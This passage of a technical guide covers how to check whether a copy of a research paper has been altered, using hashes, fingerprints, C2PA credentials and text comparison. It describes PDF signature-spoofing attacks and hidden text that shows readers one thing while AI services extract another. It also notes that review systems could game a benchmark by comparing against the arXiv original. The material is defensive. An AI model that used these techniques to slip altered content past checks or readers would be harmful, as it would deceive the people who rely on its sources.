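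Suppose instead that nobody has altered the paper, but a converter mishandles the joined letters "fi" in 100 words spread through the text. Each garbled word changes five sequences, so the texts share 4,496 out of 5,496, and the overlap falls to about 0.82. The harmless copy scores much lower than the altered one, so any threshold that accepts the harmless copy also accepts the altered one.

Storing every sequence takes a lot of space, so most systems keep a short summary. MinHash, a common method, runs all the sequences through a set of hash functions, often 128, and keeps the smallest result from each. For any one function, the probability that two texts have the same smallest result equals their overlap, so the share of matching results estimates *J*.

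The probability that all 128 results match for the original battery paper and the altered copy, giving them identical fingerprints, is 0.998¹²⁸, or about 77%.

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which ISO published as a standard in 2024, combines similarity fingerprints with a cryptographic hash. Anyone can compute the code from a file without registering it. Its main parts cover:

- the title and other descriptive metadata
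- the content, such as the extracted text
- the similarity of the files' raw data
- the exact bytes

A checker can find that a PDF has the same text fingerprint as the publisher's file but different bytes. A download mark would also produce this result, so the checker can't use it to tell a marked copy from one with a changed number.

The ISCC's text fingerprint can miss errors in a scientific paper's numbers. The reference software removes spaces and punctuation before computing it, which turns 1.3 into 13, so a scan that had lost every decimal point would have the same text fingerprint as the original. The part computed from the file's exact bytes is normally shortened to 64 bits as well. Someone who makes both files could find two with the same 64-bit value after roughly 4 billion attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, so a careful checker needs the full 256-bit hash.

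Similarity fingerprints are still useful for finding the right document. An agent with an untitled PDF could search a collection of fingerprints, identify the battery paper and fetch the official text. A builder could also use fingerprints to group copies of the same paper, so the agent doesn't count five reposts as five sources. Fingerprints would probably miss the rewritten preprints on SSRN, because a paraphrase shares few five-word sequences with its source. Confirming that a copy matches the official text requires a word-by-word comparison, which can also locate a changed number.

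### Timestamps, public logs and a registry for papers

A hash can also help establish when a file existed. In the usual system for trusted timestamps, someone sends a file's hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it. The authority never needs to see the file. Someone who timestamped the battery paper's PDF on the day of publication could later show that the file already existed then.

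A timestamp doesn't show who wrote a paper or that its content is authentic, since a forger can also get one for a fake. An agent's builder could use timestamps to show an auditor that a saved copy hasn't changed since the agent read it.

A public append-only log gives stronger protection, because its operator can't secretly change old entries. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results the same way until one hash is left, which the operator signs and publishes. Changing or deleting any entry would change this final hash, so anyone who had kept the earlier value could detect the tampering. Even in a log with a billion entries, a proof that one entry is present needs only about 30 hashes. Web browsers rely on logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

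The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the final hashes they receive. Some data providers use a blockchain for the same purpose. One provider wrote in *Metadata change suggestion* that it records its datasets' hashes on Ethereum.

No service of this kind covers research papers in general, but people have built or proposed parts of one. Hash Archive downloads a file from any web address a user enters, computes its hashes and keeps the result. Users can search for a hash to find the addresses where the service has seen that file. The stored hashes could reveal that a website has replaced a PDF, but only if someone had submitted the address before the change, and they won't show which copy is authentic.

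Elliott and colleagues propose that citations of data should include a SHA-256 hash. A reader could then verify the data wherever they found it, and could use a registry to look for another copy if the original address stopped working. In their earlier work on biodiversity datasets, 20% to 75% of the web addresses, depending on the collection, had stopped working or led to changed content within two years. They call these "signed citations", which is a little confusing because nobody signs them with a key. A forger could therefore write one containing the hash of a fake.

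In *DOI registrant using digital fingerprints of JATS files*, Ellerman suggests a system for papers in JATS, an XML format for journal articles. Authors would use cryptographic hashes to record statements about their documents, and a DOI would lead to the file those statements identify. Hashing the XML seems a better basis for a registry than hashing PDFs, because a publisher can keep one XML file for each version and mark only the PDFs it sends to readers. But most readers and agents have the PDF, so they would need a reliable way to get from it to the XML.

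A registry would also have to control who can add a hash for a paper. Otherwise, a forger could register the altered copy under the battery paper's DOI. The organisation that registered the DOI is the obvious choice, although a fraudulent publisher could still register hashes for its own fakes. When a publisher corrects a paper, the registry should keep the old hash with its dates, so that a checker can recognise an outdated copy instead of suspecting tampering.

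Crossref and DataCite already have the members and the records, so adding a field for hashes would probably be easier than starting a separate registry. Persuading thousands of publishers to fill it in and update it with every correction would be harder. A new service would also need lasting funding. In the discussion of Ellerman's proposal, one participant mentioned an earlier hash archive by Ben Trask that could find copies of a file from its hash, but said it seemed to be offline.

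## Verifying signatures and Content Credentials

A published hash helps only if the checker can find it and trusts the place that published it, but a digital signature can be stored in the file itself. If the publisher of the battery paper had signed its PDF, an agent that found a copy on an academic social network could confirm that the text was the publisher's, even if the official page was behind a paywall. Very few journals seem to sign their articles now, so an agent will rarely be able to use this check on a paper.

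### What a signature adds to a hash

A signer has a pair of linked keys: a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign the PDF, the publisher's software computes the file's hash *h* and combines it with the private key:

*s* = Sign(private key, *h*)

The reader's software computes the hash of its own copy and tests it together with the signature and the public key:

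Verify(public key, *h*, *s*) = valid or invalid

If someone has changed 1.3 to 1.8 in the file, its hash no longer matches the signed hash, and the signature check fails. Without the original signer's private key, a forger can't make a new signature that passes. But they can sign the altered file with their own key, so the reader also needs to know whose key made the signature.

A certificate is a statement by an organisation called a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular company, person or device. Software comes with a list of authorities to trust, and it accepts a key if a chain of certificates connects the key to one of them. If someone steals the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects only readers whose software checks for revocation.

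*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed content is true. Like a matching hash, a valid signature also doesn't show that a paper is current, so a signed article would still pass verification after its retraction.

### HTTPS authenticates a domain

Websites use the same kind of certificate. When an agent's tool opens a page over HTTPS, the tool checks that the server has a key for the domain in the address, and the two encrypt the connection so that nobody on the network between them can change 1.3 to 1.8 unnoticed. But the certificate doesn't authenticate the documents on the domain, and anyone who controls a domain can get a certificate for it.

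The clone of ScienceDirect with an extra "s" in its address and the new owner of the *Russian Law Journal*'s old domain could therefore both have valid certificates. HTTPS also can't reveal whether someone altered a file before the server sent it.

The protection ends when the download finishes. A saved PDF doesn't contain proof of which site it came from, so an auditor who receives it months later can rely only on the agent's log. The auditor could still check a signature inside the file. The signature would also expose a change made by an attacker who controls the agent's fetching tool, as long as the agent checks it with software that the attacker doesn't control.

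### Ordinary PDF signatures

The PDF format has its own signatures, which people use mostly for contracts and official documents. A signature covers the bytes before and after the space reserved for it in the file. Software can add changes at the end of the file without altering the earlier bytes, so a second person can sign a contract without breaking the first signature. But a viewer displays the newest version of the document, while the first signature covers only the older one.

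In 2019 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed how to change what a signed PDF displays while the viewer still reports a valid signature. Of the 22 desktop viewers they tested, 21 were vulnerable to at least one of these methods:

- adding new content at the end in a form that the viewer doesn't recognise as a later change
- moving some of the signed bytes, so that the signature still matches them but the viewer displays other content
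- damaging the signature's own data, so that the viewer can't run the check but reports success anyway

The same group later described an attack in which the forger prepares a document with hidden content, gets someone to sign it, and then reveals the hidden content with a change that PDF viewers accept as harmless. A dishonest author could try this on a publisher that signs the author's own PDF. The attack doesn't let an outsider alter someone else's paper, because the publisher has already signed a file without hidden content.

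Makers of the major viewers have fixed many of these flaws, but a research agent may use a less careful PDF library. A builder can make the program require that the signature cover everything except the reserved space, and that this space contain only the signature. If a file has legitimate additions after the signed part, the program can remove them before extracting the text.

### What Content Credentials contain

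Content Credentials are a newer way to sign a file together with its history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC, publishes the specification. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), version 2.4 of the specification was current in July 2026 and supports PDFs and common Office files as well as images, audio and video.

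C2PA (2026) sets out the structure in version 2.3 of the specification, published that January:

| Part | What it is | Example for the battery paper |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | Statements about the file | The software that made the PDF, and the PDF's hash |
| Claim | A list of the assertions, with a hash of each | One entry for the software and one for the PDF's hash |
| Claim signature | A signature on the claim | Made with the signer's private key |
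| Manifest | All of the above in one package | Usually stored inside the PDF |

If a forger changes a number in the file from 1.3 to 1.8, the file's hash no longer matches the one recorded in the assertion. If they update the assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they update the claim too, the signature no longer verifies. They can then only remove the credentials or sign the file again under another name.

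The file's hash links the file exactly to its manifest, and the specification calls this link a hard binding. Because the manifest sits inside the file, the signing software has to leave the manifest's bytes out of the hash. It may also leave out other metadata, such as a photo's location.

A soft binding links a file to its manifest more loosely, through an invisible watermark or a similarity fingerprint. If someone strips the manifest, a checker can use either one to look for it in an online repository. An altered copy can lead to the same manifest, so the checker still has to compare the exact hash.

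C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three methods in version 2.4 for attaching a manifest to text. Ordinary text carries the manifest as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Structured text, such as source code, carries it in a comment or a block at the top, and a web page carries it in a script or a link. A tool that turns pages into clean text for a language model could easily delete the manifest in all these cases, so a builder should run the check before converting the page.

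### Validating a signed PDF

An agent can check a PDF's credentials in five steps:

1. Find the manifest.
2. Compute the file's hash without the excluded bytes and compare it with the hash in the manifest.
3. Check the signature on the claim, and the hash of each assertion.
4. Check the signer's certificate against a trust list, and check whether the authority has revoked it.
5. Read the edit history and the name of the signer.

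*Content Authenticity and PDF* (Rosenthol, 2021), written when the system was new, describes the manifest in a PDF as an embedded file identified by a label. Each signed update adds another manifest that refers to the previous one. The last manifest is the active one, and only its hash can match the file in its present state. A publisher can also add an ordinary PDF signature, but only after the manifest is in place, and the hash then leaves out the space reserved for that signature.

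The third step should include the timestamp, if there is one. It shows that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. Without a timestamp, the credentials stop being valid once the certificate expires, even if nobody has changed the file.

The edit history can have gaps. C2PA explains that if someone crops an image in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials and then opens it in one that does, the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop, although no record of it exists. Someone could likewise change a number in the battery paper with an ordinary PDF editor and then sign the result. The file would pass steps 2 and 3, and its history might not include the change. An agent shouldn't treat a short history as proof that nobody edited the text.

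### What an agent may conclude

| Result | What it shows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | A recognised product signed the file, and its protected part hasn't changed since | Look for the publisher's own signature |
| Valid, but the signer is not on the list | The protected part hasn't changed since someone signed it | Treat the file as unsigned, unless the signer is known from elsewhere |
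| Broken | Something changed after signing, or the certificate failed a check | Read the error code and compare the text with the official version |
| No credentials | Almost nothing | Look up the record as usual |

A "trusted" result means that a recognised tool signed the file. It doesn't show who wrote or published the paper. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, C2PA's current rules allow only hardware and software tools to sign manifests. A forger could therefore run the altered battery paper through a recognised tool and get a trusted result without any error in the check.

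A publisher identifies itself by adding a second signature, called an identity assertion, with its own certificate. An agent needs this signature to check a journal article, and should confirm that the certificate belongs to the publisher named in the registry's record for the DOI.

For news, IPTC runs a list of verified publishers that software can use to check these certificates. Journals would need a similar list. If Crossref ran it and admitted every Crossref member, the list would probably also have included the company that cloned 13 journals.

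Anyone can create a key, so the agent has little reason to trust a signer who isn't on any list unless the builder already has the signer's certificate from a reliable source. C2PA allows a user to keep such certificates in a private store, like an address book. A university that works with a small journal could add the journal's certificate there.

A check can fail for several reasons, and the error code helps to identify which one applies, though it doesn't show whether anyone intended to deceive. The code `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` means that the file's bytes have changed, which could result from an altered figure or from a cover page that a repository added after signing. The code `claimSignature.outsideValidity` concerns the certificate's dates, and `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` means that the authority has withdrawn the certificate.

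C2PA's documents differ on whether to be wary of a file without credentials. The deployment guidance advises readers to treat such content cautiously. The explainer's answer is "Maybe", and it warns against judging a file by whether it has credentials. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* raises the related worry that missing credentials can count against a file. The explainer's answer is clearly better for scientific papers, because nearly all authentic papers lack credentials.

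### The April 2026 security analysis

All of this assumes that the system works as designed. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, concluded that it doesn't. Their team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, included a researcher from the US National Security Agency. They examined the specification, several validators and the programme through which C2PA certifies products. They judged the system against two goals that C2PA claims and three that they consider essential:

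| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the credentials | Yes | Validators may accept a revoked certificate |
| Detect changes to the protected part of the file | Yes | The same |
| Signer and validator agree on the timestamp | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Validators agree with each other | No | One reports a file as valid and another as invalid |
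| Detect changes anywhere in the file | No | An attacker can change the excluded bytes |

The case against the two claimed goals depends on revocation, so it applies only if an attacker can sign with a compromised certificate. For example, Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another certified validator reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

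The specification lets software skip the online revocation check. The software then has to report only an informational code, `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped`, and the file can still count as valid. The specification also forbids signing software to use downloadable lists of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute this policy to concern for privacy and argue that such lists would protect privacy better than online queries, but the reason given in version 2.3 of the specification is that the lists are large and slow to download.

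The timestamp result comes from a formal analysis in which Golaszewski and colleagues modelled the core protocols mathematically to see what an attacker could do. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it with a new one. An honest timestamping authority certifies only the current time, so the new date would presumably be later than the real one. For papers, the likely harm is confusion over versions. Someone could make a signed copy of version 1 of the battery paper look newer than version 2.

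The excluded bytes are a smaller problem for a paper than for a photo. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. The specification permits exclusions only for the manifest and for metadata, so a figure in the text of a paper should be protected, though the title and author fields in the PDF's metadata might not be. Validators also have a code for extra exclusions, `assertion.dataHash.additionalExclusionsPresent`, and a strict builder can reject any file that triggers it or the code for a skipped revocation check.

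C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3, but Golaszewski and colleagues write that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA's deployment guidance, released in July 2026, doesn't mention the study. It recommends certified products and treats certification as an independent sign that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. By May, 54 products had been certified. Golaszewski and colleagues write that this certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves and involves no examination of the product or its code.

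A builder can avoid part of this dispute by testing a validator on a few files of known status, including one with a revoked certificate. The study's advice against relying on Content Credentials for legal evidence or financial disclosures seems right. Using them as one of several checks on a paper is much less risky, because the attacks the study describes either require a compromised certificate or affect only dates and metadata. Changing the text of a properly signed PDF without breaking the signature would be far harder.

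### Adoption by journals and libraries

No published count of the journals that sign their articles seems to exist, but the available evidence suggests that the number is close to zero. IPTC's list of organisations with working products, updated in July 2026, includes camera makers, AI companies and a French broadcaster, but no scholarly publisher. Even news sites have barely started using credentials. A scan reported in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found 15 images with credentials, of which 13 were valid and four came from IPTC's own website.

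Proposals for scholarly publishing have so far had somewhat different aims from checking a retrieved copy. In The Scholarly Kitchen in March 2025, Todd Carpenter recommended Content Credentials to combat manipulated images in research. A microscope or camera would sign each image, and every program that processed it would add to the record. The trade association STM was exploring a pilot. These credentials would help editors detect doctored images before publication, but an agent couldn't use them to check whether someone had altered the PDF afterwards unless the publisher signed the PDF too.

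Carpenter's article also demonstrated the main practical obstacle. After publication, he found that the blog's software had removed the credentials he had attached to the lead image.

In June 2026 The Scholarly Kitchen published a report by Carpenter, Tasha Mellins-Cohen and Monica Westin on a workshop in Cambridge about scholarly AI. The report proposes work on new standards for provenance, attribution and metrics in AI tools that use scholarly content. Such standards would be closer to what research agents need, since a signed original doesn't help an agent that discards the source of a passage. But the work is only proposed, and signed articles are still a long way off.

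In April 2026, libraries, archives and museums issued their own call to action for research, partnerships, advocacy towards industry and open sharing of results. In *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) list limited staff and resources, legal and privacy questions, and the rapid development of AI agents among the difficulties. Libraries matter because many reposts are held in their repositories, and adding a cover page or stripping metadata there would break a publisher's signature.

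### Whether publishers should sign

The best argument for signing is that it would make reposts usable. An agent could check that a number in a signed PDF had not been altered, wherever it found the file. A registry of hashes could also make this possible, but somebody would have to build it, and the agent would have to be able to reach it.

IPTC estimates that the certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the total cost to come from integrating the signing software into a publisher's workflow. A journal that publishes 20 articles a year and pays $1,000 for a certificate would spend $50 per article, before integration costs. Elsevier would spend almost nothing per article on the certificate. Small journals, which hijackers prefer, would find it hardest to afford.

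Elsevier marks each PDF that a reader downloads, and a mark added after signing would break the signature. A large publisher that does this would have to sign every download separately or put the mark in a part of the metadata that the signature doesn't cover. Either seems feasible, but signing has to be the last step before the file leaves the server.

Files also lose their credentials in transit. C2PA acknowledges that the system does not protect against complete removal of a manifest. According to the blogger Goedecke, sending an image through Facebook removes its manifest, and keeping manifests would cost platforms money because each adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes. PDFs may be more likely to keep theirs, since people often pass them on unchanged. But a forger can always remove the credentials from the battery paper, and as long as most papers are unsigned, nobody will find their absence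 odd.

Signatures on papers also have to last much longer than those on news photos. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Researchers regularly cite papers that are decades old, so a publisher that signs without a trusted timestamp would leave future readers with authentic articles whose signatures no longer validate.

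For new articles, signing still looks worthwhile for any publisher that already controls its own production and delivery. It is less useful for the millions of articles already published. A publisher could sign its archive in bulk, but each signature would show only that the publisher now distributes that file, not that an old scan matches the printed page. Copies that people have downloaded and reposted would remain unsigned, so an agent that has one would still need to compare its text with the publisher's.

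## Comparing the text of two copies

If a copy has no signature and its hash matches no known hash, a checker can still compare its words and numbers with those of another copy. This takes more work than checking a hash, so it is mainly useful to an agent that can reach only unofficial copies, or to an auditor who needs to know whether someone altered a PDF that a finished report relied on.

### Getting and cleaning the texts

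The second copy must be obtained independently of the first. Two reposts of the battery paper may both descend from one altered PDF, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that either is authentic. The manuscript in the university repository is a better choice because it normally comes from the authors. *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC* explains that Europe PMC, a free database, lists earlier versions of life science preprints with dates and links.

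The checker then extracts the text of both copies with the same program, so that many of the program's quirks appear in both texts and don't show up as differences. A rule-based program is safer for this than a language model. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on repeated editing and found that weaker models mostly lost content, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 mostly changed it. Converting a PDF once is an easier task, but any word the model did change would look like a forger's edit.

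Two faithful copies will still differ in many small ways, which the checker has to remove without removing anything important:

| What differs | How to clean it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words split at the end of a line | Join the halves | A minus sign at the end of a line disappears |
| Joined letters such as "fi" | Replace them with separate letters | A common Unicode conversion (NFKC) also turns 10⁵ into 105 |
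| Different dashes and minus signs | Turn them all into one character | Deleting them turns −0.4 into 0.4 |
| Headers, page numbers and download marks | Delete lines that recur on every page | A repeated table heading goes too |
| Invisible characters | Delete them from the working text only | They may contain a signed manifest |

Skipping this step causes false alarms. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of agents that write and check papers, wrongly flagged exact quotations because the PDF text contained joined letters and line-break hyphens. Invisible characters are mainly a problem in text from the web. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), all 130 test characters survived on every web platform, but only 20 did in a PDF.

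Some extraction errors remain after cleaning, and they can look exactly like tampering. A lost minus sign turns a decrease into an increase, and a shifted table column assigns one group's result to another. Before suspecting tampering, the checker should look at the page images to see whether only the extracted text is wrong.

### Aligning the texts and sorting the differences

An alignment program such as Python's difflib finds the longest run of words that the two texts share. It repeats this on the text before and after that run until nothing more matches, and whatever is left over is a difference. If one copy of the battery paper has "lasted 1.8 times as long" and the other has "lasted 1.3 times as long", the program matches the words on either side and reports one replaced number.

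The checker needs this list of differences rather than the overall similarity score that such programs also produce. Like a similarity fingerprint, the score hardly changes when only one number in the text differs.

The list can also be too long, because difflib reports a moved sentence as one deletion and one insertion. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni et al., 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with their journal versions. For papers that were not about COVID-19, the median change was 19.7% according to difflib but 9.4% according to Microsoft Word's track changes. The program should therefore search for a missing sentence elsewhere in the other text before reporting it as deleted.

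An agent should look first at the passage it wants to cite, and then at:

- numbers, with their signs and units
- words such as "not", "no" and "without"
- tables, cell by cell
- the conclusion in the abstract
- the reference list, where someone who wants citations would add entries

Each difference then belongs to one of these classes:

| Class | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One copy has "signifi-cant", the other "significant" | Ignore it |
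| Version | The copy gives 1.8, and so does version 1 on arXiv | Treat the copy as out of date |
| Substance | The copy gives 1.8, and no official version does | Check the page image, then stop relying on the copy |

The last two rows contain the same difference and can be told apart only by their version history. Brierley and colleagues developed a scheme for differences that affect meaning, which a builder could reuse. It records each change's location (background, results or conclusion), type and severity, which ranges from slightly altering a main conclusion to contradicting it.

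Alignment doesn't work on a translation or a paraphrase. Language models could compare the meanings of a translation and its original, but *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) found that current automatic methods did poorly at this on 224 documents in several languages. The checker can still compare the numbers in the two texts. For a paraphrase, the checker has to find the original by searching for distinctive terms.

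### How much honest versions differ

Often the only other copy available is a different version, such as a preprint when the doubtful copy is labelled as the journal article. A checker then needs to know how much papers normally change between the two versions.

The largest comparison, *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication* (2026), covers 72,644 bioRxiv preprints and their journal versions. Its abstract is on PREreview, a site for reviewing preprints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the claims from the abstract of each version, and the main claim was unchanged in 39.8% of pairs, slightly revised in 50.0% and substantially revised in 10.2%. Brierley and colleagues used human annotators and found major changes to the conclusions in 7.2% of abstracts, and in 17.2% for papers about COVID-19.

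Numbers change more often than conclusions between versions of a paper. In *Differences Between Manuscript Versions*, Malički, Jerončić and colleagues combined 67 studies and found that numerical results were among the parts that changed most often, while conclusions changed least. In *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, 27.7% of 119 trials had a substantially different result for their primary outcome in the journal, but only 1.7% had a different conclusion. *Assessment of Concordance and Discordance Among Clinical Studies Posted as Preprints* compared preprints with their later versions in high-impact journals and found that the main results differed in 12 of 37 pairs and the interpretation in 1 of 46.

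*Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* reports that the sample size was identical in 86.4% of 535 pairs of preprints and journal articles. Where it differed, the journal version usually had the larger sample.

Most of this evidence is from medicine, and much of it is from the pandemic, when authors and journals were in a hurry. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) found only small differences between arXiv preprints and their published versions on five measures of text similarity. Changing a digit barely affects these measures, so the study doesn't show how often the numbers changed.

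A changed number is therefore weak evidence of tampering when the copies are different versions. A reversed conclusion is much stronger evidence, since only one of the 184 abstracts that Brierley and colleagues examined contradicted its earlier version. A repost that makes a bolder claim than the journal article could easily be an old preprint, even if it looks altered to promote a product. In the study of 72,644 pairs, claims became more cautious in 8.4% and more confident in 4.2%.

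These rates don't apply if both copies are the same version. The texts should then be identical apart from layout and extraction errors, and a single unexplained difference in a number is a good reason to stop using the copy.

### Text that only software can read

A PDF stores how a page looks separately from the text that software extracts, and the two can differ. A page could display 1.3 while the extracted text has 1.8. The agent would then report 1.8, and an auditor who opened the file would see nothing wrong with the page.

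Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, tested 25 ways of producing such a mismatch on seven commercial AI services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12, and the worst to 21. Some methods add text that a reader can't see, while others use a font that displays one character where the file records another. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) reports that PDF programs can also interpret the same file differently, so opening it in a second program isn't a reliable check.

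Since there are so many ways to hide text, *PhantomLint* (2025) argues that detection shouldn't depend on recognising a particular one. The general method is to turn each page into an image, read it with character recognition, and compare the result with the extracted text. Liu and Ming found that this takes more than 20 seconds per paper on average, so checking a report with 40 sources would take over 13 minutes. An agent can save most of that time by checking only the pages it cites.

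A builder shouldn't assume that an AI service already reads page images. None of the 25 methods worked on Gemini's web chat in documents of up to 80 pages, but 21 worked in a document of 120 pages. Liu and Ming suspect that the service switches to text extraction for long files to save money.

Most mismatches are probably innocent. Liu and Ming also wrote a fast scanner for suspicious structures and ran it on 4,722 published papers. It flagged the fonts in 6.81% of them, the reading order in 3.08%, and hidden text in only 0.11%. These were recent papers in security and AI. Hidden text is much more common in older literature, because a searchable scan normally has an invisible text layer over the page image. *IntraGuard* (2026) describes how conference organisers can also deliberately hide text in submissions to stop reviewers from handing them to a chatbot.

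Hidden text doesn't prove that someone tampered with a paper, so the checker should find out what the hidden text contains. If it repeats the visible text, it is harmless. If it gives a different result from the visible text, the agent should use only the visible text.

### Checking a single copy against itself

When no second copy is available, the checker can still test whether the paper's numbers agree with each other. If the battery paper's abstract gives the ratio of coated to ordinary cell life as 1.8, but a table lists 650 charging cycles for coated cells and 500 for ordinary ones, the abstract is wrong, because 650 / 500 = 1.3.

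The numbers in a medical paper can be checked against each other in a similar way. Suppose a trial reports a hazard ratio for death of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.95, meaning that patients who received the drug died at a rate about 18% lower than the others. If someone changes the 0.82 to 1.22 but leaves the interval unchanged, the new value lies outside the interval, and a simple program can detect this.

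A change to 0.92 would stay inside the interval, but a slightly better test catches it. Researchers usually calculate these intervals on a logarithmic scale, so the hazard ratio should be close to the square root of the two limits multiplied together:

√(0.71 × 0.95) ≈ 0.82

A careful forger can pass both tests by replacing all three figures with their reciprocals. One divided by 0.82 is 1.22, so the line now reads 1.22 (1.05 to 1.41), and √(1.05 × 1.41) is again 1.22. The p-value, about 0.008, is still correct. The drug now appears to raise the death rate by 22%, and a reader can't detect the change from the line alone.

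To detect it, the checker needs another copy of the paper, a table with the number of deaths in each group, or the trial registry. Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues note in *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model* that ClinicalTrials.gov lets readers compare a trial's planned outcomes with the published ones. The planned outcomes alone don't show whether the drug helped, so the registry settles the question only if the researchers also posted their results there. The checker should also read which group the ratio uses as its baseline, because an honest author who swaps the groups gets the same inverted figures.

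Another test checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible. Suppose 20 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives 69/20 = 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 70/20 = 3.50, so a mean of 3.47 is impossible. Researchers call this the GRIM test, and *Tools of the data detective* describes it along with related methods.

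With 20 answers, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so the test would catch about 80% of random changes to the decimals. It would miss a change from 3.45 to 3.95, because 79/20 = 3.95. For means with two decimals, the test works only with fewer than 100 answers, so it could not rule out 3.47 if each of the 20 people answered five questions and the paper averaged all 100 answers. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied the test to four papers from one laboratory at Cornell, allowed ambiguous values such as 0.125 to round either way.

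A program called statcheck similarly checks p-values by recalculating them from the other statistics in the paper. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, validation studies found that its sensitivity was above 83% and its specificity above 96%.

Failing one of these tests shows that a number is wrong, but not who made the mistake. *Tools of the data detective* attributes most impossible means to carelessness by the researchers. If the publisher's version contains the same impossible mean, the copy is authentic and the paper has an error. Passing the tests is even weaker evidence, since most numbers in a paper can't be checked this way.

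### Asking a language model to find the change

Language models can look for many more kinds of contradiction. AI tools now help with peer review, so researchers have begun to measure this ability by planting errors in real papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 in ten psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) used 145 errors to test two older models.

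| Test | Errors found by the best system | What the systems found hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | Misquoted sources (at best 47% in astrophysics) |
| Litvak | 71% | Deleted information |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 72% | Small local edits, such as a changed sign or number (47%) |
| Alharbi | 25% | Reversed trends (none found with the ordinary prompt) |

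The best systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested found 91% of numerical errors, about twice the rate for small edits in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. This is probably because many of those numerical errors contradicted something else in the paper; for example, the abstract might give a different number from the results. A forger who changes 1.3 to 1.8 everywhere in the battery paper leaves no such contradiction, so the detection rate would probably be far lower than in either study.

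The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. Alharbi's models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to compare the abstract, results, tables and figures. Using more than one model also helps, because different models find different errors. The best system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 errors, but all the systems together found 93.

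Models have quickly improved at finding errors in papers. In *FLAWS* (2025), no model could locate more than half of the errors planted in papers outside machine learning, even with ten guesses. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (June 2026) reported finding 89.7% of 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science. These came from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), a collection of errors acknowledged by authors or in retraction notices. Finding a flawed proof is harder in most ways than noticing a changed digit, but a reader who follows the argument can at least see the flaw.

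False alarms are the larger problem for checking copies. Zubeldia and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 10% for most systems, but this is the share of a system's criticisms that were clearly wrong, not the share of unaltered papers that it criticised. Their own system, Skepthical, raised 106 criticisms of 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% of them were clearly false. Most of the rest presumably concerned real weaknesses in the original papers, but all 106 are false alarms for a checker who wants to know whether someone altered the copy.

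Older models were even less selective. When Thelwall gave three of them the full text of published articles, Gemma 3 reported "clear errors" in almost every article. A model's report of errors in a paper is therefore almost no evidence that the copy is bad. It is more useful as a list of places to compare with another copy.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers and found that systems were less likely to notice those further from a paper's main claims. They also point out that a system could get around the test by finding the original paper on arXiv and comparing the two versions. This comparison is the best available method for checking a copy.

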